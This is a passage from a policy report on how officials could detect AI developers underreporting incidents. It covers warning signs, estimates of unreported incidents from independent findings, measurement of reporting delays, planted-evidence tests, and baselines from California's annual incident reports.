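| Sign | How to measure it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer near misses | Near misses per serious accident, and per million hours of work by AI agents | Developers have become safer |
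| More news from second sources | Share of incidents that officials first heard about from a victim, employee or journalist | Whistleblower channels have improved |
| Longer delays | Days from the first employee's warning to the report | Incidents have become harder to understand |
| Vaguer reports | Share that name the exact model, cause and affected systems | Security rules forbid more detail |
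| Less testing | Number and difficulty of tests run, from computer records | New tests need fewer runs |

A raw count of reports can mislead because developers keep running more agents. If a company files 24 near-miss reports in each half of the year, but its agents work three times as many hours in the second half, its reports per hour have fallen by two-thirds. A company could also pad the count with trivial errors, as polluters in the United States may have done with paperwork. Officials should have someone grade a random sample of reports by seriousness before they compare totals.

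Comparing developers' reports with incidents that other people find independently gives a rough estimate of how many go unreported. Suppose developers report 30 incidents in a year and others find 10, six of which developers also reported. That suggests developers report about 60% of incidents, so the real total is around 50 (30 divided by 0.6). If the counts are the same the next year but only two of the 10 overlap, the share falls to 20% and the estimated total rises to 150. The method assumes that outsiders are equally likely to find reported and unreported incidents. But both groups tend to notice the biggest attacks, so the true number of unreported incidents is probably higher than the estimate. With only 10 outside cases, the estimate could also vary widely by chance.

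Measuring reporting delays requires a fixed waiting period, to avoid the bias towards short delays in Manifold's list. After the end of June, for example, an authority could calculate what share of the known incidents that began between January and March had been reported by developers within 90 days. It could then do the same for each later quarter. Outside evaluators would need to check the dates against the developer's own alerts and messages, since a developer can make a delay look shorter by claiming to have discovered the incident later than it did.

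Officials could also test whether reports reach them. With the agreement of a few senior people at a developer, an outside team could plant harmless evidence of a break-in. If staff found the evidence in eight of ten exercises but the authority heard about only three, the company failed to pass on five. Officials could survey staff anonymously too, asking whether they had seen something in the past six months that should have led to a report but didn't.

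All of these measurements need a baseline from before a new power takes effect. California's Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature an annual report on incidents, starting from 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* page. A single total would be of little use as a baseline. If the office also published how long developers took to report and how often it heard from someone else first, Congress could compare those figures with later ones if a federal power to stop a developer took effect.
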